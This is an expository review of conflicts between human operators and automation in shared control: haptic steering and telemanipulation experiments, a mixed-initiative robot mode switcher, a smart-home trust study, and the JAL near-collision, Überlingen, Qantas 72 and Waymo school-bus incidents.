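Smisek also discusses goal conflicts, writing that support becomes counterproductive if the operator has a very different preference about how to do the task, or even about which task to do. His example is a lane-keeping system whose sensor malfunctions and picks up a parallel lane. By the definitions used here, this is an information-gathering conflict, because the software would follow the driver's lane if it had located that lane correctly.

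The dissertation treats inaccurate models of the surroundings as a separate problem. For example, if the software for a robot inserting a peg into a hole has the hole's position slightly wrong, the guidance pulls the peg to one side. The operator feels both this pull and the actual contact forces through the same handle. Smisek found that the two kinds of force interact in a way that can hide the error from the operator, which can be unsafe. Operators who can't feel the error can hardly object to it.

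To address goal conflicts, Smisek tried to give operators a quick way to change the machine's authority. In a path-following task, a sensor measured how hard they gripped the handle. A firmer grip strengthened the guidance in one version and weakened it in the other. Operators performed better with the adaptable guidance than with manual control or weak fixed guidance, and it substantially reduced the effort they needed to cope with conflicts and disturbances.

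Both versions are plausible because a physical signal can be ambiguous. A person may grip harder either to take over or to keep the machine's help. Smisek warns of the same ambiguity in systems that adapt automatically to the stiffness of the operator's arm. An operator who stiffens their arm to regain control might cause the machine to push harder and overrule them.

### When exploring looks like poor driving

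A conflict can also arise from a rule about progress instead of distance. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, where operator and software could both change the robot's mode, the robot either followed a joypad or drove itself to a point that the operator had clicked on a map. The software, called the control switcher, judged whoever was driving by a simple measure:

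error = ideal speed towards the goal − actual speed towards the goal

A route planner calculated the ideal speed from the map, without accounting for obstacles not marked on it. The switcher smoothed the error over time so that a brief slowdown would not trigger a switch. The researchers set the error threshold using records of earlier trials in which operators chose when to switch modes.

The first version switched far too often in a pilot test, so the researchers replaced it with one that used graded categories, such as "small" and "large" error, and made an exception for reversing. A reversing robot makes no progress towards its goal, but its operator is probably trying to get it out of a corner, so the new version left the operator in charge.

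Sixteen people tested the improved switcher by driving a robot through a simulated maze, where sensor noise disturbed the robot's navigation in one area and a puzzle distracted the operator in another. They finished in 374 seconds on average, compared with 419 seconds when only the operator could switch modes, and rated their workload lower. But the operator-only data came from the same people seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

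In the second experiment, twelve people drove a real robot through university offices in a simulated search for disaster victims. Stuffed animals represented the victims, and the operators also had to identify hazard signs. The switcher's advantage disappeared:

| | Joypad only | Operator can switch | Operator and software can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 366 s | 328 s | 350 s |
| Average number of mode switches | none | 9.1 | 15.1 |

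The 22-second difference between the two switching systems was not statistically significant, but the increase in switches was. The software made only 3.4 of the 15.1 switches. Operators probably made many of the others to take back control, since the paper describes control passing back and forth between operator and software. Operators took longer in runs where the software intervened more often. The interventions may have slowed them down, or the software may have intervened more often because they were already slow.

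Some conflicts began when an operator left the planned route to get a closer look at a hazard sign or to improve the light on it. The switcher detected a lack of progress towards the centre of the room and turned on autonomous driving. The operator and the software had different goals, but this was not always an intention conflict in the strict sense. If the operator wanted the robot to stand beside the sign, clicking on that spot would have given the software the new goal, and the same movement would then have counted as progress. But an operator who wanted to look around freely had no destination to enter. The error measure only rewarded speed towards a fixed point, so exploring would have been rated poorly however much information the software had about the room.

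Other conflicts arose at an office entrance that the researchers had narrowed with a box missing from the planner's map. Operators who struggled to squeeze past the box were slow compared with the planner's ideal speed, which assumed a clear doorway. This was a conflict about data, since adding the box to the map would have lowered the ideal speed. Turning on autonomous driving was also a poor remedy, because the researchers had placed the box there to make autonomous navigation difficult.

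The switcher responded to both situations the same way because it reduced them to the same number. Participants said they generally trusted it, but that it was sometimes intrusive and kept them from driving freely.

### Conflict and trust

In *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023) used a web simulation of a smart home, rather than a vehicle, to study how such interventions affect trust. In one scenario, the user comes home on a summer afternoon and turns on the lights, and the home turns them off again to save energy. The user tries again, with the same result. This is an intention conflict because the user and the system both detect that the lights are on but have different goals for them.

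The experiment varied the number and intensity of conflicts, how often the home acted, and its level of automation. At level 0 the home only carried out commands, at level 1 it gave information or suggestions, at level 2 it asked for confirmation before acting, and at level 3 it acted without asking or telling the user. The analysis included 128 of the 324 responses.

Trust and acceptance were significantly lower in the scenarios with intense conflict. Trust averaged 5.7, compared with 6.3 in scenarios with little or no conflict, a modest difference given how widely answers varied. How often the home acted did not significantly affect trust or acceptance. Halvachi and colleagues conclude that conflict damages trust more at higher levels of automation, and recommend giving users more control where conflicts are likely.

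That conclusion has some support. When there was little conflict, people trusted the fully automatic home about as much as the one that only carried out commands, and when conflict was intense, they trusted it less. But average trust was lowest at level 1, where the home only made suggestions, so trust did not fall steadily as automation increased. Under intense conflict, people also trusted a home that asked for confirmation about as much as one that only carried out commands. It is also unclear what would count as a conflict at level 0, where the home makes no decisions. Halvachi and colleagues measured trust after a first short encounter and claim no validity beyond their simulation, so the results are weak evidence about pilots or robot operators who work with a system every day.

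### Relaxing the rule in advance

Designers can try to prevent conflicts by writing exceptions into the rule, such as the one for reversing in the mobile robot's switcher. The researchers had anticipated that manoeuvre, but they did not expect operators to want a closer look at the signs, because they had placed every sign where it was visible from the centre of its room. The switcher also had to wait a couple of seconds between mode changes, but conflicts still occurred because operators often needed longer than that to finish what they were doing.

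Another option is to move the boundary where the repulsive force begins. In what Smisek calls a protected region, the force begins at a safe distance from an object, such as a fragile electronic module. In mediated contact, it begins at the object's surface, so the operator can touch the object and feel a force calculated from a model of it. Touching the object also improves the model, because the robot's force sensor detects where contact actually occurs and the software updates the model to match.

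The European Space Agency used this method in September 2015, when the astronaut Andreas Mogensen controlled a rover in the Netherlands from the International Space Station and inserted a peg into a hole. A protected region around the hole would have made the task impossible, but the designers knew beforehand that the task required contact. An aircraft that sometimes has to inspect a wall and sometimes only has to fly past it needs someone or something to select the right boundary each time.

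### What it costs to wait

A designer who does not know when the operator will need to get close to things can leave the operator free to do so and let the system intervene only when a collision is otherwise unavoidable. The Delft parameters allow a rough estimate of the effect. At 5 metres per second, the force field starts to push back when the aircraft is 25.5 metres from a wall. The aircraft needs 12.5 metres to stop, and its rotor takes up another 1.5, so full braking could in principle wait until it is 14 metres away. This would give the operator another 11.5 metres but leave no margin for error. The rotor would hit the wall at about 2.2 metres per second if sensing and braking started half a second late, and at about 1.4 metres per second if the range sensor overestimated the distance by one metre.

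The margin needed is much smaller at low speed. During a half-second delay, the aircraft travels half a metre at 1 metre per second, compared with 2.5 metres at top speed. Inspections are usually slow, so a system could allow for such delays and still let the aircraft come close. The Delft field already shrinks as the aircraft slows down, but its two-second look-ahead still takes up 2 metres at 1 metre per second. Reducing the look-ahead to half a second would free 1.5 metres for the operator.

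Late intervention also takes away the operator's chance to correct the machine. With an early, gentle push, the operator has time to feel what the machine is doing and to accept or resist it. A system that intervenes only at the last point where braking still works has to override the operator, because half a second of resistance would cause a collision if the obstacle is real. Such a system would conflict with its operator less often, but if it mistook a cloud of steam for a wall, the operator would have no time to stop it from braking.

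## What happens when the operator sees something the machine does not?

An operator who recognises a cloud of steam on camera still has to act on that knowledge while the machine is already braking or pushing back. Researchers have recreated this situation in driving simulators and with robot arms. They hide an object from the software, or misreport its position, and measure how well people cope.

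### Why the two sides have different data

Sensors and people both have a limited range and field of view. A range sensor at bumper height can miss a branch at windscreen height that the driver sees easily, while the driver can't see a low post behind the car. Materials also cause errors. A laser range sensor can register tall grass as solid. Both people and laser sensors can miss a glass door, the sensor because its beam passes through the glass and returns from the wall behind it.

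Many machines rely on a stored map or model of their surroundings. Van Oosterhout (2012), in *Robustness of Haptic Shared Control Against Model Inaccuracies During Telemanipulation*, lists four ways such a model can differ from the real world: it may place an object too far to one side, turn it to the wrong angle, warp it, or leave it out. Van Oosterhout, Wildenbeest and colleagues (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Tele-Manipulation*, trace these mismatches to unexpected objects, structures that bend and inaccurate sensors. Their example is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, where the remote-controlled equipment that has to remove a nine-tonne segment deforms and can end up 80 millimetres from where its model places it. Even a model updated in real time can be about 5 millimetres out.

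Data can also be out of date by fractions of a second. In a simulator study by Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), *Who's the Boss?*, the software took 0.3 seconds to plan a steering path and then followed it for another 0.3 seconds. The car travelled at 10 metres per second, so the path was always based on measurements taken 3 to 6 metres earlier. A remote operator's view can also be out of date, because video takes time to arrive.

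Some of what people know never reaches a sensor. A crane operator may have heard that a colleague loosened a bracket, and a driver may know that the school on the corner is about to let out. Software can use such facts only if somebody enters them, and often there is no way to enter them.

### Obstacles that only the driver can see

Griffiths and Gillespie's *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (2005) tested a spring-like steering system that had no data about the obstacles in its path. Eleven people drove along the centreline of a simulated road at 24 kilometres per hour, with 30 orange cylinders standing on that line in each five-minute run. The system kept steering towards the middle of the road, so it would have hit every cylinder if the driver had not intervened. The drivers knew that avoiding the cylinders was entirely up to them.

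The motor resisted only weakly. Its stiffness was 1.2 newton metres per radian, and its torque stopped rising at 0.82 newton metres, when the wheel was about 39 degrees from the recommended angle. The paper's percentages correspond to drivers hitting 2 of 330 cylinders without the steering help and 10 of 330 with it. This increase was statistically significant, although drivers with the help still avoided 97 per cent of the cylinders.

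In a second experiment, the same people drove with a blank screen and pressed a key whenever they needed a one-second glimpse of the road. With the steering help, they asked for 29 per cent fewer glimpses, but collisions rose from 6 to 21 out of 330. They also did not save their glimpses for the moments before an obstacle.

Griffiths and Gillespie count the reduced need to look as a benefit, which it is on an empty road. But on this road, looking was the only way to detect a cylinder. The software helped with the part of the task it had data for, and drivers then gathered less of the data it lacked. When drivers had only glimpses, the increase in collisions with help was larger than in the first experiment and significant on one of two statistical tests, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the increase disappeared. The increase did shrink when drivers had a full view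 but also had to identify which of three loudspeakers had played a tone. They then hit 12 cylinders without help and 15 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

*Who's the Boss?* made the test more even by hiding obstacles from both the driver and the software. Eleven drivers each met ten cylinders per run. The researchers left two cylinders off the driver's screen and withheld the coordinates of another two from the software. Drivers knew this, but not which cylinders were affected. They had about four seconds to react to a cylinder they could see.

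The study compared three ways of dividing the work. In haptic shared control, driver and motor both turned the wheel. In the "autopilot" arrangement, the software steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. In "active safety", the driver steered until the software predicted a collision and took over completely. The table gives the number of cylinders hit:

| | Only the driver could see it | Only the software detected it | Both detected it |
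|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic shared control | 2 of 66 | 3 of 66 | 1 of 198 |
| Autopilot | 1 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 5 of 198 |
| Active safety | 0 of 66 | 19 of 66 | 3 of 198 |

Drivers avoided almost every cylinder that only they could see. In two of the three arrangements, they met no resistance. Pressing the button switched the autopilot off, and the active safety software never intervened because it had detected nothing. In the third, haptic shared control, they had to steer against the motor. They still avoided 64 of 66 cylinders, but on average they started to swerve about a quarter of a second later, and swung wider, than when the software had also detected the cylinder.

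The researchers had set the motor's strength so that drivers could easily override it, but part of the motor's command grew for as long as the driver's wheel angle differed from the software's. If the gap stayed constant, the command would double within half a second. However, the software recalculated its path every 0.3 seconds, starting from the current wheel angle, which tended to close the gap. A driver who turned the wheel early could therefore change the software's plan, even though the software had no data about the cylinder.

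### One second to react

In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) gave 48 drivers about one second to react to an obstacle. The simulated car was travelling at 60 kilometres per hour when pedestrians, deer or other vehicles suddenly entered the lane from the right and stopped. Software then steered the car around them to the left.

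Each driver had one of three steering wheels. The motor applied 5.96 newton metres per radian of disagreement on the soft wheel and 18.46 on the stiff wheel. At 20 degrees of disagreement, this comes to about 2.1 and 6.4 newton metres, both well above the limit that Griffiths and Gillespie had set. The software disconnected the third wheel from the car during an intervention, so drivers could feel its torque but not change the car's course.

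The software avoided obstacles correctly in the first nine test drives. In the tenth it failed without warning. For half of the drivers it did nothing when an obstacle appeared. For the other half it swerved into oncoming traffic although their lane was clear. The table again gives the number of collisions:

| | Soft wheel | Stiff wheel | Disconnected wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead, software works | 29 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
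| Obstacle ahead, software does nothing | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Clear lane, software swerves into traffic | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The false swerve is the clearest case of an operator with better information. Five of eight drivers with the soft wheel prevented the collision, compared with one of eight with the stiff wheel. Drivers with the stiff wheel said they recognised the failure but found it hard to overrule the motor in time. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that surprise added to the effort. Drivers who see an obstacle are already watching for the software's response, but on a clear road they have no reason to expect one.

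When the software did nothing, no motor opposed the driver, so the motor's stiffness at that moment cannot explain the collisions. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but drivers with the disconnected wheel said they had relied on the software and had reacted late or not at all. All the drivers had been told in the instructions that the automation would always help. Those with the disconnected wheel could see the obstacle but did not know that the software would not steer.

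The soft wheel performed worst when the software intervened correctly. Its 29 collisions happened even though both the driver and the software had detected the obstacle, probably because startled drivers steered against the intervention. The soft wheel led to 18 more collisions than the stiff one per 100 real emergencies, but 50 fewer per 100 false swerves. By a rough calculation, it would therefore lead to fewer collisions overall only if more than about one in four interventions were false. This figure is very uncertain because each group had only eight drivers, and the calculation treats all collisions as equally serious, including those with oncoming traffic. Still, real systems would have to be very unreliable for the soft wheel to prevent more collisions than it allowed.

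### A hole in the wrong place

Researchers can give the software the wrong position for its target, as in Smisek's example of the misplaced hole, instead of hiding an obstacle from it.

Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, had a robot arm insert a peg into a hole, a stand-in for drilling in aircraft production. The software planned its movement to where the hole should have been. The researchers moved the real hole up to 30 millimetres to one side and also varied its height. A person at a separate workstation watched through a camera at the end of the arm and moved the peg with a motorised handle. A computer mixed the two inputs:

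combined position = α × machine's position + (1 − α) × human's position

The machine's share of control, α, depended on the probability that the peg had not yet reached the surface. The software had no data on the actual error, so its designers supplied a typical one, with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. Their formula sets the machine's share at 98 per cent when the peg is 20 millimetres from the expected surface, 84 per cent at 10 millimetres and 50 per cent at the surface. The software therefore did most of the steering in open space and gave the operator more control where its model was most likely to be wrong.

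The forces on the handle were light. A virtual spring pulled the person towards the machine's path with at most about 2.3 newtons at a distance of 30 millimetres and softened near the surface. The person also had to push through a separate, stiffer force that signalled surfaces.

On its own, the robot failed more than half the time when the hole was more than 6 millimetres from its expected place. With the operator's help, it succeeded in all 70 runs, including those with an error of 30 millimetres. The average time rose from 4.52 to 5.79 seconds. In one typical run with an error of 20 millimetres, the operator noticed the error on camera after about 4.2 seconds and had inserted the peg by 5.4 seconds.

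All 70 runs came from one person who was familiar with the system, so they show that such a correction is possible but are weak evidence of how often other people would manage it. The mixing also makes the correction awkward. If the shares are equal and the machine's target lies 30 millimetres to the left of the hole, the operator has to aim 30 millimetres to the right of the hole for the peg to reach it. Above all, the method depends on a realistic estimate of the machine's error. If the designers had assumed a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the machine would still have held 98 per cent of the control 2 millimetres from the surface, even though its target would have been just as far from the hole.

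Van Oosterhout and colleagues studied what happens when the operator cannot see an error in the machine's guidance. Fourteen people used a motorised handle to slide a virtual welding tool into a tube with a clearance of 0.1 millimetres. Guiding forces pulled them along a recommended path, which was either correct or off by 7.5 or 17.5 millimetres. The larger error pointed the tool at the rim of the tube. In contact with the tube, the guidance had a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, so these errors correspond to misleading pulls of about 2.3 and 5.3 newtons. Operators saw the task only from above, in line with the error, which hid it. They knew the guidance might be inaccurate, but had to detect any error by feel.

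Correct guidance helped, but inaccurate guidance could make performance worse, depending on the size and direction of the error. Most of the harm arose while the tool was sliding into the tube, where it could jam. Van Oosterhout reports that even with a small error of 7.5 millimetres, guidance let people perform better and with less effort than they did without it. An earlier experiment with errors of this size, *Haptic shared control improves hot cell remote handling despite controller inaccuracies*, came to the same conclusion.

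The researchers had also expected that feeling the contact forces more clearly would help people detect and cope with wrong guidance. They compared a high-quality handle with a deliberately poor one and found no evidence that the better handle helped. This fits Smisek's finding that guidance forces can mask contact forces. It also suggests that people relied mostly on sight in the robot experiment of Owan and colleagues, although the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

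### Is the human's view the better one?

In most of these experiments, the researchers made sure the human was right by hiding the obstacles from the software or moving the hole, so the person only had to notice and act. The success rates therefore measure how well people can overrule a machine that is wrong, not how often a person who disagrees with a machine is right.

*Who's the Boss?* tested the reverse case by hiding cylinders from the driver but not from the software. Driving alone, people hit all 66 of them. With haptic shared control they hit 3 of 66, so they mostly let the wheel turn even though the road ahead looked empty. With the active safety arrangement they hit 19 of 66, even though the software took over with a stronger motor. Drivers may have held the wheel straight because they saw no reason to turn, or the software may have intervened too late. The collision counts alone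 are not enough to tell which.

A driver who feels the wheel turn on an apparently empty road has to weigh their own view of the road against the pull, which is a kind of advice from the machine. The right response differed between the two driving studies by Bhardwaj and colleagues. In *Who's the Boss?*, the software never reacted to nonexistent obstacles, and drivers knew that they could not see some of the real ones. An unexplained pull was therefore strong evidence of an obstacle, and drivers were right to yield. In the emergency experiment, drivers were right to resist, because they could see every obstacle and the only unexplained pull took them into oncoming traffic.

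Drivers felt much the same thing in their hands in both cases. To choose correctly, they also have to know how often the software raises false alarms and how often drivers miss something, which they can't tell by looking through the windscreen. The drivers in *Who's the Boss?* had been told about the hidden obstacles. Those in the emergency experiment had been told that the automation would always help, which misled half of them on the final drive.

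Remote operators are at a further disadvantage because they depend on cameras. In the experiment by Owan and colleagues, the operator could not see the hole until the peg was near it, so for most of the movement the machine's wrong estimate was the best one available. In van Oosterhout's experiment, the view from above hid the one error that mattered. Video also conveys no sense of touch. Tummala and Hartmann (2026) point out in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* that an operator who sees a robot's gripper but gets no signal about contact forces or slipping has less information for deciding what to do next.

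People can also introduce errors of their own without noticing. In a pilot test for the welding task, several operators rested their arm on the guiding force, which carried about half the arm's weight, or about 9 newtons. As a result, they moved the tool steadily below the recommended path. That much force would stretch a spring of 300 newtons per metre by 30 millimetres, more than the largest deliberate error in the study. The researchers had to add an upward force to compensate before they could test anything else.

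How well someone judges a scene may depend on who moves the camera. Tummala and Hartmann cite experiments in which people judged distance and the slant of surfaces more accurately when their own movements produced the changing image than when they sat still and watched a replay of it. An operator watching video from a camera that software steers might therefore judge distances less accurately than one who steers the camera, even if the pictures are identical. But the experiments did not involve remote operators, and control does not always help. People finding their way through a maze by touch did worse when they chose the route than when they followed a prescribed one.

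### Competing over where to look

So far, the operator and the machine have each had their own data. When they share a sensor, they can also conflict over which data to collect next. Suppose a drone has one movable camera. The operator turns it sideways to inspect a crack, but the software needs it to face forwards to detect cables in the flight path. They conflict even though neither has made a mistake about what they have already sensed.

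Tummala and Hartmann offer a vocabulary for such cases. They describe sensing as something an agent controls in three ways:

- Mechanistic control physically shapes the signal, for example by moving a camera or sending out a laser pulse.
- Strategic control adjusts the sensing in response to what has come in so far, or gives more attention to one part of it.
- Agentic control is the choice of how to sense, together with the authority to make that choice.

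The one who chooses where to look need not carry out the movement. An operator can select a place to inspect while a drone works out how to fly there, or a robot can explore by itself and pass control to a person on difficult ground. Limits on movement, bandwidth or feedback can also leave the person in charge of a sensor with few useful ways to control it. Tummala and Hartmann warn that a mismatch between the user's intentions, the machine's actions and the feedback the user gets can undermine control over sensing. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiment on people and machines competing for a camera.

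A conflict over steering can also be a conflict over where the camera points. If the camera is fixed to the robot, turning the robot also turns the camera. In the simulated search for disaster victims, when the software turned the robot away from a hazard sign, the operator lost the view of the sign as well as control of the wheels.

The rover in front of the tall shape can show what lies behind such a conflict, with the same values as before: +10 for driving through grass, −100 for hitting something solid and 0 for stopping. Suppose a close look with the camera would settle which it is. If *p* is the probability that the shape is solid, the look is worth the difference between deciding with its result and deciding without it:

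value of the look = 10 × (1 − p) − the larger of 0 and (10 − 110p)

The software estimates a 70 per cent chance of "solid", so it values looking ahead at 3. The operator, who has seen something like grass from a distance, estimates the chance at 2 per cent and values looking ahead at only 2. If both value turning the camera towards a side path at 2.5, the software will point the camera ahead and the operator will point it to the side.

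Pooling their data, as before, gives a probability of about 4.5 per cent. The look ahead is now worth about 4.5 to both, so they agree to take it. The operator had been too sure to find it worthwhile, and the software's estimate had been so far in the other direction that it would have stopped in most cases anyway. A look is most valuable when the decision is close, and the pooled estimate makes it closer than either separate estimate did.

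The outcome changes if the operator is searching for injured people and values the view of the side path at 20, while the software's only objective is to avoid collisions and it assigns that view a value of 0. Sharing data about the tall shape will not resolve their disagreement, because they need the camera for different purposes. This is an intention conflict, even though they disagree only about what information to gather. In either case, a second camera would end the competition if the radio link can carry both pictures.

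## What have such conflicts led to outside the laboratory?

In the experiments, the researchers decided in advance which side would be right, but after an accident, investigators have to work this out from flight recorders, radio recordings and interviews. They have done so for three aviation cases in which human and machine disagreed, and are still investigating a driverless car that passed a school bus after a human helper gave it a wrong answer. All four cases count as conflicts, but only the third aviation case comes close to shared control in the strict sense, because in the others one side just gave advice or instructions.

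### Two airliners over Japan

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether any is getting dangerously close. The first alert, "traffic, traffic", only draws the crew's attention to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots still do the flying, so this coordination fails if one crew does the opposite of its instruction.

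On 31 January 2001, Japan Airlines Flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing through about 37,000 feet. Flight 958, a DC-10 of the same airline, was cruising at that altitude on a crossing course. According to the Aviation Safety Network, a trainee controller noticed the danger and should have ordered the DC-10 to descend, but gave the order to the 747 instead. The 747 had begun to descend when its TCAS instructed it to climb. The pilot kept descending, according to the interim official report, as covered in The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001). The DC-10 descended too, because its crew followed their own TCAS instruction to do so.

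Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission puts the near-collision between 35,500 and 35,700 feet. The 747's evasive manoeuvres seriously injured nine people on board and slightly injured another 91. Nobody on the DC-10 was hurt.

FlightGlobal reported at the time that the crews had each other in sight. The 747's captain therefore had the controller's order, the contrary instruction from TCAS and his own view of the DC-10 to go on. He could not see the other crew's TCAS instruction, because the system does not display it. According to *On this Day in Japan*, an account in the magazine Tokyo Weekender, he also believed that he had too little thrust to climb and might stall.

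Everyone involved wanted the aircraft to miss each other, so their goals did not conflict. If the controller and the captain had known which flight was which and that the DC-10 was about to descend, neither would have had a reason to send the 747 down as well. By the pooling test, this was an information-gathering conflict. But pooling their information would not necessarily have favoured the TCAS instruction. If the captain was right about his thrust, it might have been better for the 747 to keep descending and the DC-10 to stay high.

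In statements that EUROCONTROL reproduces, the DC-10's captain recalled that he and his first officer pulled back on their controls almost simultaneously, and that a big aircraft, the 747, then passed below them. The first officer recalled seeing the 747 lower its nose when it was just off his wingtip. By pulling up, the DC-10's crew abandoned the descent they had begun on TCAS's instruction. The 747 captain's decision to disregard TCAS had helped create the danger, but good visibility let both crews react to what they saw.

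### The collision at Überlingen

Seventeen months later, two crews in a similar position had no such chance, because it was night. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both were under the control of a centre in Zurich. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

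| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 56 | The Tupolev's commander reports the other aircraft in sight |
| 50 | TCAS gives both crews the first alert |
| 43 | The controller starts to order the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev begins to descend; TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing |
| 34 | The Boeing's pilot begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
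| 13 | The Boeing's crew report by radio that they are descending on TCAS's instruction |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev |

All 71 people died. The controller had noticed the danger too late to keep the prescribed distance between the aircraft. His colleague was resting, so he was working alone at two workstations. Maintenance had disabled the visual warning on his radar screens, and he had spent time trying to call an airport about a delayed Airbus over a faulty telephone system. Controllers in Karlsruhe, across the border, had recognised the danger and tried to phone him but got no answer.

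He also did not know what TCAS had instructed the crews to do. When the Boeing's crew reported their descent, the Airbus crew was calling him on another frequency, and he missed the report. His radar image updated only every 12 seconds, so it did not show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision. By then he had turned his attention to the Airbus, believing he had solved the problem.

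The Tupolev's crew received both instructions and discussed them. The copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The pilot at the controls pulled back briefly, which stopped the rate of descent from increasing, but pushed forward again after the controller's second order. Only the copilot commented when TCAS issued its stronger instruction.

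Seeing the Boeing did not help the Tupolev's crew decide what to do. When the commander first reported seeing it, it was about 20 kilometres away and looked as wide as a 1.5-millimetre object held one metre from the eye. When TCAS issued its climb instruction, the equivalent width was still only 2.3 millimetres. The BFU concluded that, on a dark night with no reference points, neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height or flight path well enough to choose a manoeuvre. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was ahead to the right, when it was ahead to the left, and the instructor apparently searched the wrong part of the sky.

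Either instruction would probably have worked alone. The BFU found that the controller's order would have averted the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The controller expected the Boeing to stay level, but the TCAS instructions depended on the Tupolev climbing. The crucial missing information was therefore what the other aircraft would do, rather than where it was.

As in the Japanese case, the pooling test points to an information-gathering conflict. The BFU offers three possible reasons for the instructor's decision but could not choose among them. He may have had great confidence in air traffic control, doubted that TCAS entitled him to deviate from a controller's order, or not known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction. Although the second reason looks like a difference in constraints, because it concerns whom a pilot must obey, an instructor who knew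 that the Boeing was descending into his path would hardly have kept descending just to follow the order. The third reason would be a gap in his understanding of the system, which could have led him to misjudge the situation even with complete data about both aircraft.

The Tupolev's operating manual did not make clear whether pilots should follow air traffic control or TCAS when the two conflicted. It described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. The Tupolev's crew had attended a TCAS course without simulator practice. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator, but their scenarios, like those generally used in the industry, did not include a controller contradicting TCAS.

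One crew followed the controller's order, and the Boeing crew followed the TCAS instruction. The BFU considers the Boeing crew's response correct, but they died as well. The Japanese commission completed its final report on the 2001 near-collision on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the crash. It recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization state explicitly that pilots should comply with TCAS instructions, and warn of the dangers of doing the opposite.

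### False data and an unresponsive stick

Unlike TCAS, which leaves the flying to the pilots and can be disregarded, the flight control computers on Qantas Flight 72 acted by themselves, and for about two seconds the captain could not stop them. The Airbus A330 was cruising from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when the computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces this to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the computers can lower the nose to reduce it.

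The aircraft had three units that measured the angle of attack and other quantities. Normally the computers used the average of the first two units' angle-ofattack values. If one of these deviated clearly from the other values, the computers ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and used a stored value. This method handled single errors well, but not repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Unit 1 produced spikes like these, probably because it attached the labels of some measurements to the values of others.

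The pilots already had good reason to distrust the data. According to the ATSB, the captain's speed and altitude displays were fluctuating, while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady. The crew received warnings that the aircraft was about to stall and that it was flying too fast, although nothing else indicated either problem. The captain therefore flew by the steady instruments. However, no message on the crew's screen indicated a problem with the flight controls.

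When the nose dropped, the captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick. The aircraft took about two seconds to respond, losing 150 feet in that time, and had descended 690 feet before he could return to the original altitude. The movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling, and at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Following the instructions on their screen, the crew switched the captain's attitude and heading data to another unit. Less than three minutes after the first drop, the computers pushed the nose down again, and again the captain's stick had no effect at first.

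The captain and the software both aimed to keep the aircraft flying safely, so this was not an intention conflict. In the scheme of Itoh and colleagues, the conflict was largely in information processing. The software acted on false sensor data, as in an information-gathering conflict, but the computers were also receiving correct values from the other two units and combined the data badly. Another correct sensor would not necessarily have helped if the same algorithm had still let the spikes through. Airbus therefore redesigned the algorithm.

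The captain's response was stronger and better informed than the computers', but it had no effect until they stopped commanding the nose down. His sidestick sent commands to the same computers that were acting on the false data, so he had no opposing force to overpower. Abbink and colleagues' objection that input mixing gives the machine final control applies here.

### A human gives the wrong answer

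The BFU found that the Tupolev's instructor had no better basis for a decision than TCAS. The Qantas captain, by contrast, clearly had better data than his flight computers. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo robotaxi behaved correctly until a human helped it. Drivers there must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights while children get on or off. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (The Star, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its vehicles in December 2025 after officials counted at least 19 times they had illegally passed stopped school buses since the start of the school year. The recall involved a software update, but School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that the incidents continued.

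Most of these reports reveal little about conflicts between a human and a machine, because a robotaxi has no human driver who could have objected at the time. One exception occurred on 12 January 2026. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo then sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who helps the software interpret a situation: "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

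According to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), another vehicle then passed the bus, and the agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove on past the extended stop arms. In total, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and there were no crashes.

If the agent and the company both wanted the car to obey the law, the conflict was over a fact rather than a goal. The car's question was an attempt to pool information, but it made things worse because the agent's answer was wrong and the car acted on it. A poor video image, a delay or a hasty look could each have caused the error, and each would require a different remedy. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the full investigation to take 12 to 24 months, which would put the final report in 2027 or early 2028.

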